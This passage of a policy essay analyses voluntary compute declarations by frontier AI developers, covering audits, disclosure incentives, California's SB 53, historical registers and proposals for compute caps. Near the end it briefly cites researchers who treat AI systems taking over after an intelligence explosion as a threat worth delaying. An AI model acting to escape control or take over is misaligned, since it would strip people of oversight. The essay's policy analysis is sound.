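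His comparison applies to compute audits, though perhaps less strongly, because a second auditor can check a compute total by adding up the same log, while a judgement that a model is safe depends more on opinion. An auditor who wanted to please the developer could still do so when classifying doubtful jobs. Developers could pay into a common fund that assigned the auditors and had a second firm repeat some of the audits.

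### Which checks are worth their cost

The judgements in the last column below are for a developer in Developer A's position, which may exceed its declared budget without penalty.

| Check | What it can show | Readiness | Suitable without a limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job log, with a sample of jobs | How the company divided its declared work | Companies could build it now | Yes |
| Invoices, deliveries and electricity bills | Total chip-hours at known sites | Records already exist | Yes |
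| Interviews and whistleblowing | Missing sites and misclassified work | Nearly ready, but of uncertain effectiveness | Yes |
| Re-running short segments | Whether training happened as described | Not secure against a determined cheat | For a few segments |
| Current sensors on every chip | Whether chips trained, served or stood idle | Early experiments | No |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs new equipment | No |
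| Signed logs from chips | Which software each chip ran | Secure versions need more research | Only if the chips already support it |
| Proofs of model replies | That a given model answered a customer | Prototype | No |

Auditors of a non-binding declaration can concentrate on the largest jobs. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors enforcing a slowdown start with the jobs that use the most compute, and the same order makes sense here. If 200 jobs accounted for 90% of Developer A's chip-hours, a small team could examine all of them and sample the rest. Even a $10 million audit would add only about 0.14% to the cost of Developer A's $7.2 billion project.

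A binding limit would justify more expensive evidence, partly because a company that could not legally continue would have more reason to hide its work. A limit also makes small errors important. If the law allowed 5.0×10^27 FLOP, Developer A's 5.1×10^27 would be illegal, but an auditor with a 6% margin of error could not confidently say so. The same audit would be enough to check a declaration, because it would confirm that Developer A had used roughly what it reported and would easily have exposed a report of 4.2×10^27.

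## Why a developer would declare truthfully without a binding limit

An audit would probably expose a false report, but no law obliges Developer A to hire an auditor or declare anything. When Developer A publishes its budget in January, the project has no records yet for an auditor to check, so readers can only ask whether the company has more to gain from a true figure or a false one.

### Reasons to misstate

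Developer A has several reasons to understate its training compute. A very large project attracts attention from regulators, journalists and campaigners, and perhaps leads to calls for a limit. Rivals who expect a modest project may order fewer chips. A low figure in the final report would make the company look efficient. If the project used more than the declared 5.1×10^27 FLOP, the company might still report that figure to avoid admitting that it had planned badly.

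Developer A also has reasons to publish a figure that is too high. Investors may take a large budget as a sign that the company will keep up with its rivals, and researchers like to work where chips are plentiful. A smaller competitor might abandon a project if it thought Developer A's would be twice as large. OpenAI's leaked memo about its lead over Anthropic in gigawatts suggests that companies use computing power to look strong.

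A binding limit would give developers another reason to understate, because an honest figure above it would stop the project. Without a limit, that reason disappears. The existing thresholds give them little reason to understate, because a project of 2×10^27 would bring the same duties. The other reasons to understate remain, as do all the reasons to overstate.

The two sets of reasons partly offset each other if the figure is public. Developer A might want regulators to believe the figure is 3×10^27 and investors to believe it is 8×10^27, but a single published figure can't mislead both in the direction it wants. A separate confidential filing would let the developer give regulators a different figure, so the government should check that the total it receives matches the public one.

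### If nobody can check the figure

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it carries no direct penalty and nobody can verify it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, in which a sender knows a number, a receiver doesn't, and the receiver's response to the sender's message affects them both. If their interests differ somewhat, the receiver can't trust an exact figure, and the sender can credibly convey only a range that contains the number.

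Suppose a rival knows that Developer A's budget is between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP and considers every point in that range equally likely on a logarithmic scale. The rival wants to match its own plans to the true figure, while Developer A wants the rival to act as if the budget were 20% lower. If Developer A states an exact figure, the rival will suspect that it is understated by 20%. If the rival corrects for this, Developer A will understate the figure by more.

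In the simplest version of the model, where each side's loss grows with the square of the error, Developer A can credibly convey only whether its budget is above or below 4.9×10^27. A rival who hears "below" plans for about 2.2×10^27, and one who hears "above" plans for about 7.0×10^27. A developer with a budget of exactly 4.9×10^27 would like the rival to plan for 4.0×10^27, which is equally far from both figures in ratio terms, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. A developer with a larger budget prefers to say "above", because 2.2×10^27 is lower than it wants the rival to plan for.

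Developer A's true budget is 5.1×10^27, so it says "above", and the rival prepares for a project almost 40% larger than the real one. Developer A could credibly distinguish five ranges if it wanted the rival to act on a figure only 5% too low, but nothing it said would convey any information if it wanted a figure more than about 44% too low. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative way of communicating.

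Competitors have reason to doubt each other's uncheckable declarations. In a race, a developer may want its rival to do as little as possible, whatever the developer's true budget is, and the rival should then ignore the declared figure. Two companies that would both prefer to go slowly are in a better position, but a company secretly planning an enormous training run would also claim to be going slowly. Uncheckable declarations should work better with a government that only wants to know when to have its testers ready, since a developer that also wants prompt testing has little reason to give false dates.

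### If somebody can check it

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981. In their models, the sender can withhold information but can't lie, because the receiver can check whatever the sender discloses. Surprisingly, almost every sender discloses.

Suppose five developers plan projects of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10×10^27 FLOP. Each can prove its figure, and each wants a regulator to think its project is small. The regulator knows the five figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all five stay silent, the regulator assumes each plans the average, 5.4×10^27. The developers planning 2, 3 and 5 therefore do better by proving their figures. The average of the remaining two is 8.5, so the developer planning 7 also proves its figure, and the regulator can infer that the one still silent plans 10.

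The argument depends on conditions that training compute only partly meets. The most obvious is that somebody can check the figure. Auditors can check reported use against invoices and logs, but in January they can check only the inputs to a budget, such as the number of chips and the rental dates, and not whether the company intends to stop at 5.1×10^27.

The audience also has to know whether the developer would want to overstate or understate the project's size. A regulator might take silence to mean an alarmingly large project, while an investor might take it to mean a disappointingly small one. A silent developer then loses less with either audience than the model predicts. People also can't notice a developer's silence about a project they don't know exists.

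Developers must also have little to lose by disclosing. Suppose each of the five developers dislikes revealing its figure to rivals as much as having the regulator overestimate its project by 2×10^27. The developers planning 2 and 3 still publish. So does the one planning 5, because the regulator would otherwise assume 7.3. Publishing would spare the developer planning 7 an overestimate of only 1.5, so it stays silent, as does the developer with the largest project. A company that cites trade secrets may therefore be hiding an enormous project or may really be protecting trade secrets.

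*What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) introduces the subject with the example of a company selling its shares for the first time. Its officers present an audited financial statement, an earnings forecast reviewed by its bankers and an impressive demonstration. In a recent case, Anthropic's filing for its share sale gave no breakdown of its compute use. The company still raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the shares rose by more than a third on their first day. Investors may have paid less because of the missing figures, but they clearly didn't assume the worst.

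### Making a lie expensive

A developer can also support its figure with what economists call a costly signal, an action that would cost a liar more than an honest company. If Developer A declared that it would use 10×10^27 FLOP over 100 days, it would be declaring a project that needs about 2.9 million H100-equivalents and costs $14 billion. A signed contract for that many chips would make the claim believable, because a company planning a project half the size would be unlikely to pay for them.

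Large compute contracts are better evidence of how much capacity a developer will have than of how much training it will do. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI. Anthropic could use all of that capacity to serve customers rather than to train models.

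Supporting a low figure this way is harder but possible. If Developer A declared 2×10^27, it could rent 900,000 of its 1.5 million H100-equivalents to another company for the length of the project. An honest developer would lose little, since it doesn't need those chips and would earn rent on them, but one secretly planning to use 5.1×10^27 would lose chips it needed. Inviting an auditor works similarly, because any company pays the fee but only a dishonest one risks exposure. The invitation is much weaker evidence of honesty if the company can stop the auditor from publishing.

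*Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) studies a sender who can use both cheap talk and messages that are costly to falsify. As that cost shrinks, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk, so a trivial penalty for a false declaration would achieve very little.

### When a false figure pays

Let G be what the developer gains from a false figure, p the chance that somebody exposes it, and L what the developer then loses. A developer that cares only about the expected result will lie if

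G > p × L.

The table applies this to two false reports by Developer A, which used 5.1×10^27 FLOP. In the earlier comparison, the chance of a flag was about 10% for a reported figure of 4.2×10^27 and 56% for 2×10^27. The chances of exposure from outside evidence are half of these, because the table assumes that half of all flags lead to proof. The chances of exposure with an audit are guesses, and the dollar amounts are invented.

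| | Small misstatement | Large misstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Published figure (10^27 FLOP) | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Gain, G | $20 million | $200 million |
| Loss if exposed, L | $200 million | $1 billion |
| Chance of exposure, outside evidence only | 5% | 28% |
| Expected loss | $10 million | $280 million |
| Chance of exposure with an audit | 80% | 95% |
| Expected loss | $160 million | $950 million |

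A developer benefits from the small misstatement only if there is no audit, and doesn't benefit from the large one either way. The chance of exposure would have to be at least 10% to deter the small misstatement and at least 20% to deter the large one.

These results are sensitive to the assumptions behind them. If Developer A knows the verifier's cut-off in advance, it can publish 2.4×10^27, and the large misstatement then becomes worthwhile too. The company's leaders will also act on their own estimate of the chance of exposure, which may be far from the true chance. If exposure takes years, the executives who benefited may have left by then.

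A scheme can also reduce G by delaying publication of the declared figure until after the training run. This would remove most of the benefit of misleading rivals, because much of it comes from their acting on the false figure while the project is under way.

### What the law adds to the loss

Larsen and Dean recommend that companies publish compute disclosures through a channel where misreporting is penalized. They would begin with the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move to financial filings or a regulation with serious penalties.

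American securities law bans false or misleading statements that investors might rely on, if they are "material", meaning a reasonable investor would consider them important. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, covers shares in private companies as well as listed ones. A report of past compute use is a statement of fact, so a company that knowingly falsified it could face investor lawsuits and SEC action.

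A declared budget has more protection because it concerns the future. A 1995 law protects listed companies from private lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, or that investors can't prove the company knew to be false. The law doesn't protect statements made in an initial public offering or stop the SEC from bringing its own case. If Developer A honestly planned to use 5.1×10^27 and then used 8×10^27, it would face little legal risk. The risk would be greater if a dated internal plan showed that it had intended to use 8×10^27 all along.

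Securities law probably deters overstatement more than understatement. Investors who paid too much for shares because of an inflated budget have an obvious complaint. If a company understates its compute, its accounts will still show the money it spent, and investors may not care how many operations the money bought. Strauss and O'Reilly note that the SEC requires oil and gas producers to report their output, prices and costs under common definitions, and they want similar rules for tokens. If the SEC did the same for training compute, companies would find it harder to argue that a false figure was unimportant.

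*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. The law's ban on false statements, in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, covers only statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages that risk, and whether a large developer is following its own published framework, so it does not cover a compute total posted on a web page. If Developer A promised in its framework to declare a budget before each project and report its use afterwards, the ban would cover a false claim to have kept that promise.

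The ban doesn't distinguish between plans and past events, but it exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. An honest and reasonable budget that turns out wrong therefore doesn't violate it. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so it could drop the promise before its next project. It may redact trade secrets from the published text, but it must explain why and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare a redacted figure with the developer's records.

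California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, or 0.014% of the cost of Developer A's $7.2 billion project, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. Under the deterrence condition, a $1 million loss would not deter even the small misstatement, no matter how likely exposure was. The legislature had reduced the maximum from $10 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis, but $10 million would not have been enough either.

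### Employees, business partners and reputation

SB 53 also protects some employees who report problems to the authorities or to managers who can investigate. To be protected, according to the California Legislature, an employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated the act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that the Attorney General will publish an annual anonymized summary of the reports.

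*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people the law protects. It now covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, and no longer covers contractors. The people who schedule jobs, pay cloud bills and maintain machines know the most about a compute total, but many of them wouldn't qualify. Even an employee who did qualify might not be protected when reporting a false total, unless the company had put the declaration in its framework.

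Employees are the people most likely to expose a false budget before the project starts. Someone who has seen an internal plan to use 8×10^27 FLOP knows at once that a published budget of 5.1×10^27 FLOP is false, whereas an auditor has to wait for records of the work.

Contracts can cover both budgets and reports. A lender or a large customer could require Developer A to guarantee its figures and pay compensation if they were false, though no AI developer is known to have given such a guarantee. Ordinary contracts already help because the other party also has a record. Augment mentions a SpaceX filing that revealed Anthropic's contract with xAI. A developer that claims to have rented fewer chips than its supplier reports may have to explain the difference to both companies' investors.

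Any false statement can damage a developer's reputation, but a false budget is easy to excuse because the developer can always say that its plans changed. The table compares the possible sources of loss for Developer A.

| Source of loss | False budget | False report of past use |
|---|---|---|
| Securities law | Mainly if the company knew it was false; warnings may protect it from private lawsuits | Yes, if the figure matters to investors |
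| SB 53 penalty | Only if the framework covers declarations and the company acted in bad faith | The same |
| Contracts | Only if the company guaranteed its stated plan | If it guaranteed the figure; suppliers' records also help to expose it |
| Protected employees | Can expose it before the project starts | Can expose it, if the law covers them |
| Reputation | Weak, because plans change | Stronger, once somebody has proof |

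### How companies have kept earlier promises

There are no past compute declarations to judge by, but AI companies have made other voluntary promises. Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen of them signed eight commitments to the White House on testing, security and openness. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

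In the published version, Wang and colleagues give the companies an average score of 54%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy a model. The average on that commitment was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Companies most readily published information that also helped them sell their products. All sixteen reported what their models could do, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government.

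Wang and colleagues gave no credit where they found no public evidence, although most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish any, so a score of 54% does not mean that companies broke 46% of their promises. Some companies may have protected their weights well and kept the details secret for good reasons. Other scores were generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no such models, and Meta got credit for child-protection partnerships even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

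The study is better evidence about the design of promises than about companies' honesty. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the commitments, and some were too vague to judge, such as a promise to advance privacy. Wang and colleagues recommend precise commitments that the public can verify, perhaps with a progress report after six months. A compute declaration would be much more precise, since it would give one number, the rule for counting it, and a date for the final report.

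Competition can lead a developer to drop a promise about its future conduct. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it removed that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

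Anthropic argues that one developer can't achieve some kinds of safety alone. In its new policy, as the blogger eido-askayo (2026) summarises it in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, the company warns that future safeguards may be difficult or impossible without collective action across the industry. thezvi finds the same position in the October share filing, where Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but treats the rest of pacing as a task for the whole industry together.

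Anthropic announced the change openly, so it is not an example of deception. The new policy drops a promise to stop but adds a commitment to publish Risk Reports every three to six months, with room for external review. This is mildly encouraging for declarations, because publishing a figure harms a company far less than pausing while its competitors continue.

In November, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe" (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). He gave no date or amount, so outsiders would struggle to show that the company had broken this promise. They could check much more easily whether it had published a compute budget before a project began and a report within 30 days of the project's end.

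Developer A might still stop declaring if its competitors never started. It could promise in advance to declare only as long as named rivals do the same. It could then withdraw without breaking its promise, and the rivals would have a reason to join. But making the promise conditional on competitors' behaviour makes it look more like an agreement with them, so Developer A should ask its antitrust lawyers before publishing it.

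## What declarations can change when no limit is attached

Even an accurate declaration is useful only if someone would act differently after reading it, and different readers need different parts of it. Suppose Developer A's declaration of 5.1×10^27 FLOP is honest, and a government agency tests the model from every project above 2×10^27 FLOP. Two weeks before the declaration, the panel had forecast about a 90% chance that the project would exceed 2.6×10^27 FLOP, so the agency would have planned to test the model anyway. The agency does learn something from the declared dates, because the panel didn't forecast when training would end.

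### Decisions that could depend on a declaration

Evaluators mostly need the dates. Developer A says in January that it will finish in May, which gives evaluators almost four months to find staff, write tests and negotiate access. In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a federal law under which developers would assess risks before each training run and before release, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). An outside assessor could complete the assessment before training on time only if the developer said in advance when the run would start.

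The same essay shows why an earlier declaration would have helped. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, "from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company had seen the November date. The blogger still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company's share filing had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. If Anthropic had published a dated declaration in October, outsiders could have compared the two start dates, but they would still have had to trust the company about the reason. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research, so even a documented delay to one run would not show how much its research had slowed overall.

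A government preparing for a more capable model needs the dates and some idea of scale. It might brief hospitals and power companies about new kinds of cyberattack, or arrange for officials to receive incident reports. If that takes 90 days, an agency that starts when it reads Developer A's declaration on 18 January will be ready about three weeks before the project ends on 11 May. An agency that waits for the final report might not start until June. But officials can't tell from a figure of 5.1×10^27 FLOP whether the model will be good at hacking, so it makes sense for them to start with cheap preparations and wait for test results before paying for expensive ones.

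A competitor would need more than one declaration to tell whether Developer A is accelerating. If the company declared 25×10^27 for a similar project a year later, its declared compute would have grown about fivefold, in line with the industry. A declaration of 50×10^27 would suggest acceleration. Even then, more compute would not necessarily mean faster progress. The Institute for Progress, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, notes that Anthropic's own tests show its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Compute figures would add evidence about the resources developers use, but would not settle a disagreement about results.

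### Civil plutonium

Governments have made declarations to one another for decades with no international limit on the amounts declared, and their record gives some idea of what to expect from compute declarations. The example closest in scale concerns plutonium, which countries can separate from spent reactor fuel and use in new fuel or in bombs. In 1997 Belgium, China, France, Germany, Japan, Russia, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed to publish their civil holdings every year, under guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated as INFCIRC/549. Each country reports its separated plutonium at the end of the year, usually to the nearest 100 kilograms, and estimates how much remains in spent fuel. The countries also agreed to consider balancing supply and demand, but the guidelines set no cap on holdings.

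Most of the nine have kept reporting, though sometimes late. China stopped after reporting about 41 kilograms for the end of 2016. It has since been building reprocessing plants and fast reactors that could produce far more, so it stopped reporting when other governments would have found its figures most useful. A developer might likewise stop declaring just before an unusually large project.

The IAEA passes the figures on without verifying them. Its inspectors separately check civil plutonium in the participating countries that have no nuclear weapons, but they see only some facilities in the five that do. Inspection also doesn't resolve an unclear counting rule. In 2014 the Japanese press reported that Japan had left about 640 kilograms of plutonium out of two annual reports, enough for 80 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. The plutonium was in unused fuel that an operator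 had loaded into a reactor, which then stayed shut. Officials had reasoned that fuel inside a reactor no longer belonged to the stockpile.

Publishing the figures did not stop stockpiles from growing. British holdings rose from about 55 tonnes at the end of 1996 to about 140 tonnes, and levelled off only as the country's reprocessing plants closed. Japan is better evidence that publication can change behaviour. In 2018 its Atomic Energy Commission said the country would reduce its stockpile and not let it exceed the existing level of about 47 tonnes. Foreign governments had criticised the size of the stockpile, and Japan's own figures made the criticism hard to dispute. However, Japan also publishes plutonium figures at home, so its INFCIRC/549 declarations explain at most part of the change.

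Nine countries take part in the plutonium declarations, which is close to the number of frontier developers. But plutonium lasts, so an inspector who doubts last year's figure can measure what is still in storage. Once a training run is over, an inspector has only records and the finished model. The countries also declare material they already hold, whereas a compute budget states what a developer plans to use.

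### Conventional arms

Governments set up the UN Register of Conventional Arms in 1991, after Iraq had bought a huge arsenal and invaded Kuwait. Each year, governments can voluntarily report their exports and imports of seven kinds of heavy weapon, including tanks, warships and missiles. There are no limits on these transfers under the register.

More than 120 countries reported to the register in the best year of the early 2000s, but participation fell to roughly half that or less during the 2010s. China withdrew in the late 1990s because the United States had listed its arms sales to Taiwan, and returned in 2007. Many Arab countries have seldom reported, partly because they object that the register leaves out nuclear weapons.

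An importer's failure to report matters less if the exporter reports the same sale. A few countries export most of the world's heavy weapons, so the register could cover most of the trade even with many importers missing. The two sides' reports often disagree, sometimes because one government counts a weapon when ownership passes and the other when it arrives. Auditors comparing a chip supplier's deliveries with a developer's inventory should expect similar mismatches, most of which won't involve cheating.

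The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) keeps a database of arms transfers going back to 1950. Its researchers use newspapers, specialist journals and official documents, including the UN register, and they cover countries that never report. SIPRI is therefore a much better source on Saudi Arabia's purchases than Saudi reports to the UN. Epoch AI does comparable work on compute but has less evidence, because training runs, unlike fighter jets, can't be identified from photographs.

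The founders of the UN Register of Conventional Arms hoped that countries would notice dangerous build-ups early and show restraint, but it's hard to name a purchase that any government abandoned because of it. The register did more for openness, since some governments had published little about their arms trade before. Its weapon categories also became the basis for much of the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, which does forbid certain transfers. This modestly supports the idea that a voluntary declaration can prepare the way for a binding rule, although the treaty came more than 20 years after the register.

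Comparing two parties' records, as with arms exporters and importers, works for chip sales and rented computing but not for training on a developer's own machines, where no second party keeps a record. The readers of a frontier developer's declarations also include the companies most likely to profit from knowing its plans, whereas most arms importers don't compete with their suppliers for customers.

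### Climate pledges

The Paris Agreement of 2015 requires each country to submit a new target for greenhouse gas emissions every five years and to report on its progress. Each country chooses its own target, and no international body assigns it a maximum or fines it for missing the target.

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement and made a first pledge. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. Only about a dozen of the 195 members met the February 2025 deadline for the latest round of pledges, and 64 had submitted theirs by the end of September.

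The Paris Agreement has the strongest outside checks of the three schemes. Expert teams review the countries' reports, researchers calculate emissions from fuel statistics, and satellites measure some gases directly. In 2021 the *Washington Post* found that countries' reported emissions were 8.5 to 13.3 billion tonnes a year below independent estimates. Here too, much of the disagreement was about what to count, because the rules let countries subtract the carbon absorbed by their forests.

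According to the UN Environment Programme's 2025 emissions report, the world was on course for 2.3 to 2.5°C of warming this century if countries fulfilled their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies, down from forecasts of 3 to 3.5°C at the time of the Paris Agreement in 2015. It is difficult to say how much the pledges achieved, because solar panels and batteries also became much cheaper in those ten years, and global emissions still reached a record in 2024.

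*An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, 2016) reports an experiment that isolates the effect of pledging. Volunteers played a game for money in which a group had to contribute enough to a common fund to avoid a loss. When players reviewed one another's pledges, they promised more but contributed little more. Review may work better in practice, because governments have more reason than the players to care about their reputations, but the result is a reason not to treat higher pledges as changed behaviour.

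Climate targets also differ from compute budgets because they are promises to emit less, so people can praise a country for a low target and criticise it for missing one. Developer A's budget of 5.1×10^27 is in itself no better or worse than one of 4×10^27. A country that misses its 2030 target will still face its voters and courts in 2035, whereas a frontier developer could train two more models before anyone finishes reviewing the first.

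### Could rivals become more reckless?

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, gives a reason to fear that declarations meant to reduce suspicion among competitors could increase it.

In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a capability x, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest x − s wins, so taking care slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams.

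Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can win by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. It will therefore accept defeat only if

s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

If the leader were any more careful than this, it would be overtaken. If e is 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.4 chooses a safety level of 0.8 and runs a 20% risk of disaster. A leader ahead by only 0.1 runs an 80% risk.

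If instead the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, neither can tell how much caution it can afford to give up. Each then chooses s = μ/(2e), or 1 if that is smaller. With two teams and μ = 1, the average chances of disaster are:

| Hostility, e | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |

The result depends on the strong assumptions that a single winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that the teams choose once, with no chance to react or negotiate. The right-hand column also assumes perfect information. Developer A's budget reveals only one input to its model's capability, and competitors already know a good deal from released models, published chip contracts and staff who change employers. A declaration would therefore move them only a small part of the way from the middle column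 to the right-hand one.

Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager extended the analysis in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their model, a competitor with a small lead is more likely to win but not certain to. They found that competitors who learn they are far apart race less hard, while those who learn they are close race harder. The first result is consistent with the earlier model, in which a leader whose advantage is at least e can choose full safety.

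Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to take care if they are confident that others will too. A verified compute budget could provide some of that confidence, though not between companies that would each do almost anything to win.

The objection is therefore strongest when the leading companies are nearly level. Amodei describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, so the objection deserves to be taken seriously. It applies much less to evaluators and governments, who could use a confidential declaration that competitors never saw.

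### Compute as a weakening measure

As algorithms improve, an honest total also becomes less informative, but estimates of the rate of improvement vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues found in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, a gain of roughly threefold a year. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) estimated a gain of about sixtyfold a year in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

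Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, using about a decade of data, while Scher measured how much less compute recent models needed to match the benchmark scores of earlier ones. Catching up can take less compute than advancing, partly because a developer can train its model on the outputs of a better one. Scher's higher rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the leading company will improve, though it may better indicate how soon others can copy it.

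The table shows how much compute a developer would need to match Developer A's model later, at three rates of improvement.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed in early 2028 | Compute needed in early 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.7×10^27 FLOP | 5.7×10^26 FLOP |
| 10-fold | 5.1×10^26 FLOP | 5.1×10^25 FLOP |
| 60-fold | 8.5×10^25 FLOP | 1.4×10^24 FLOP |

At the highest rate, a model as good as Developer A's would need less compute than California's threshold after one year and less than the European Union's after two.

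Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants industry-wide thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity tracks capability more closely than compute does, so efficiency gains would not undermine such thresholds in the same way. But a developer can only forecast perplexity in January and can't measure it until the model is at least partly trained.

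Efficiency gains also distort comparisons less than they distort fixed thresholds. If two developers know roughly the same techniques, the one that uses twice as much compute in the same quarter will probably have the better model, however fast the techniques are improving. Trends remain informative too. If Developer A declared 10.2×10^27 a year later, outsiders couldn't tell whether efficiency gains had made that equivalent to 6 times the original budget or 120 times. They would still know that its use of compute had doubled while the industry's largest runs were growing about fivefold a year.

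How a developer allocates its compute may reveal more than its declared training budget, because developers find new techniques partly by running experiments. Suppose Developer A cut its declared training compute from 5.1×10^27 to 2.0×10^27 FLOP and raised the compute for its small experiments from 1.8×10^27 to 6.0×10^27 FLOP. Someone who saw only the declared budget would think the company was slowing down, although it had more than tripled its experimental compute. Allocation figures are a good reply to the claim that compute no longer matters, but only if the company discloses its whole allocation.

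### Three positions on what should follow

The Institute for Progress wants transparency and preparation now. It would have the government encourage companies to move staff and compute from the riskiest research into safety work, serving customers or building applications only if automated AI research crosses a threshold for serious risk. The think tank stresses that AI could still improve much faster under this arrangement than it does today. It wants analysts to set the thresholds carefully, and has not proposed an amount of compute that would trigger action.

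Fist and colleagues would also leave disclosure of research progress voluntary. They want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage risks, but not the technical data behind their progress. Developer A's declaration would fit this approach well, because it would be useful even if nobody ever imposed a limit.

The AI Futures Project treats disclosure as a step towards a cap. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They use the term for a period in which AI systems improve their successors very rapidly. They consider a year "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI systems from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more durable.

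The cap would force Developer A to cut its full plan of 7.5×10^27 FLOP, most or all of which would count as capabilities work, by more than 60%. Its chips can perform about 1.9×10^28 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation, and the cap would allow 15% of that, or 2.8×10^27. An honest declaration lets lawmakers do this calculation before they choose a percentage. It cannot confirm the one-year delay, which depends on how soon an intelligence explosion would otherwise begin and how much having less compute would slow it, both of which are disputed.

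*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the same project as the cap, suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results they publish. Developer A would have about 0.9×10^27 FLOP a year left for everything else, less than a third of what it plans for pre-training alone. The government would adjust the percentages based on measurements of the models' capabilities. This partly addresses the problem of efficiency gains, because officials could tighten the limits if models improved faster than expected on the same compute.

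MIRI's researchers want binding limits without first waiting to see whether voluntary disclosure works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above about 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Developer A's budget is 5,100 times the ban's threshold. The agreement would also require any group of chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s to be kept in monitored facilities. It would restrict research into better algorithms as well, because they would gradually weaken a limit on compute. Developers would declare smaller runs to obtain permission, and they would have no larger runs to declare because those would be banned.

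The three groups disagree partly about how much warning there will be. If automated research speeds up over several years, the Institute for Progress can reasonably wait until a threshold is crossed before acting, but if the speedup takes a few months, the report that shows it may arrive too late for a good response. The groups also disagree about which mistake would be worse. The Institute for Progress worries about losing new medicines and economic growth to badly designed rules, whereas MIRI's researchers think that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. A declared budget can't settle which mistake is worse, though a series of them would provide some evidence about how quickly research is speeding up.

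### The US–China talks

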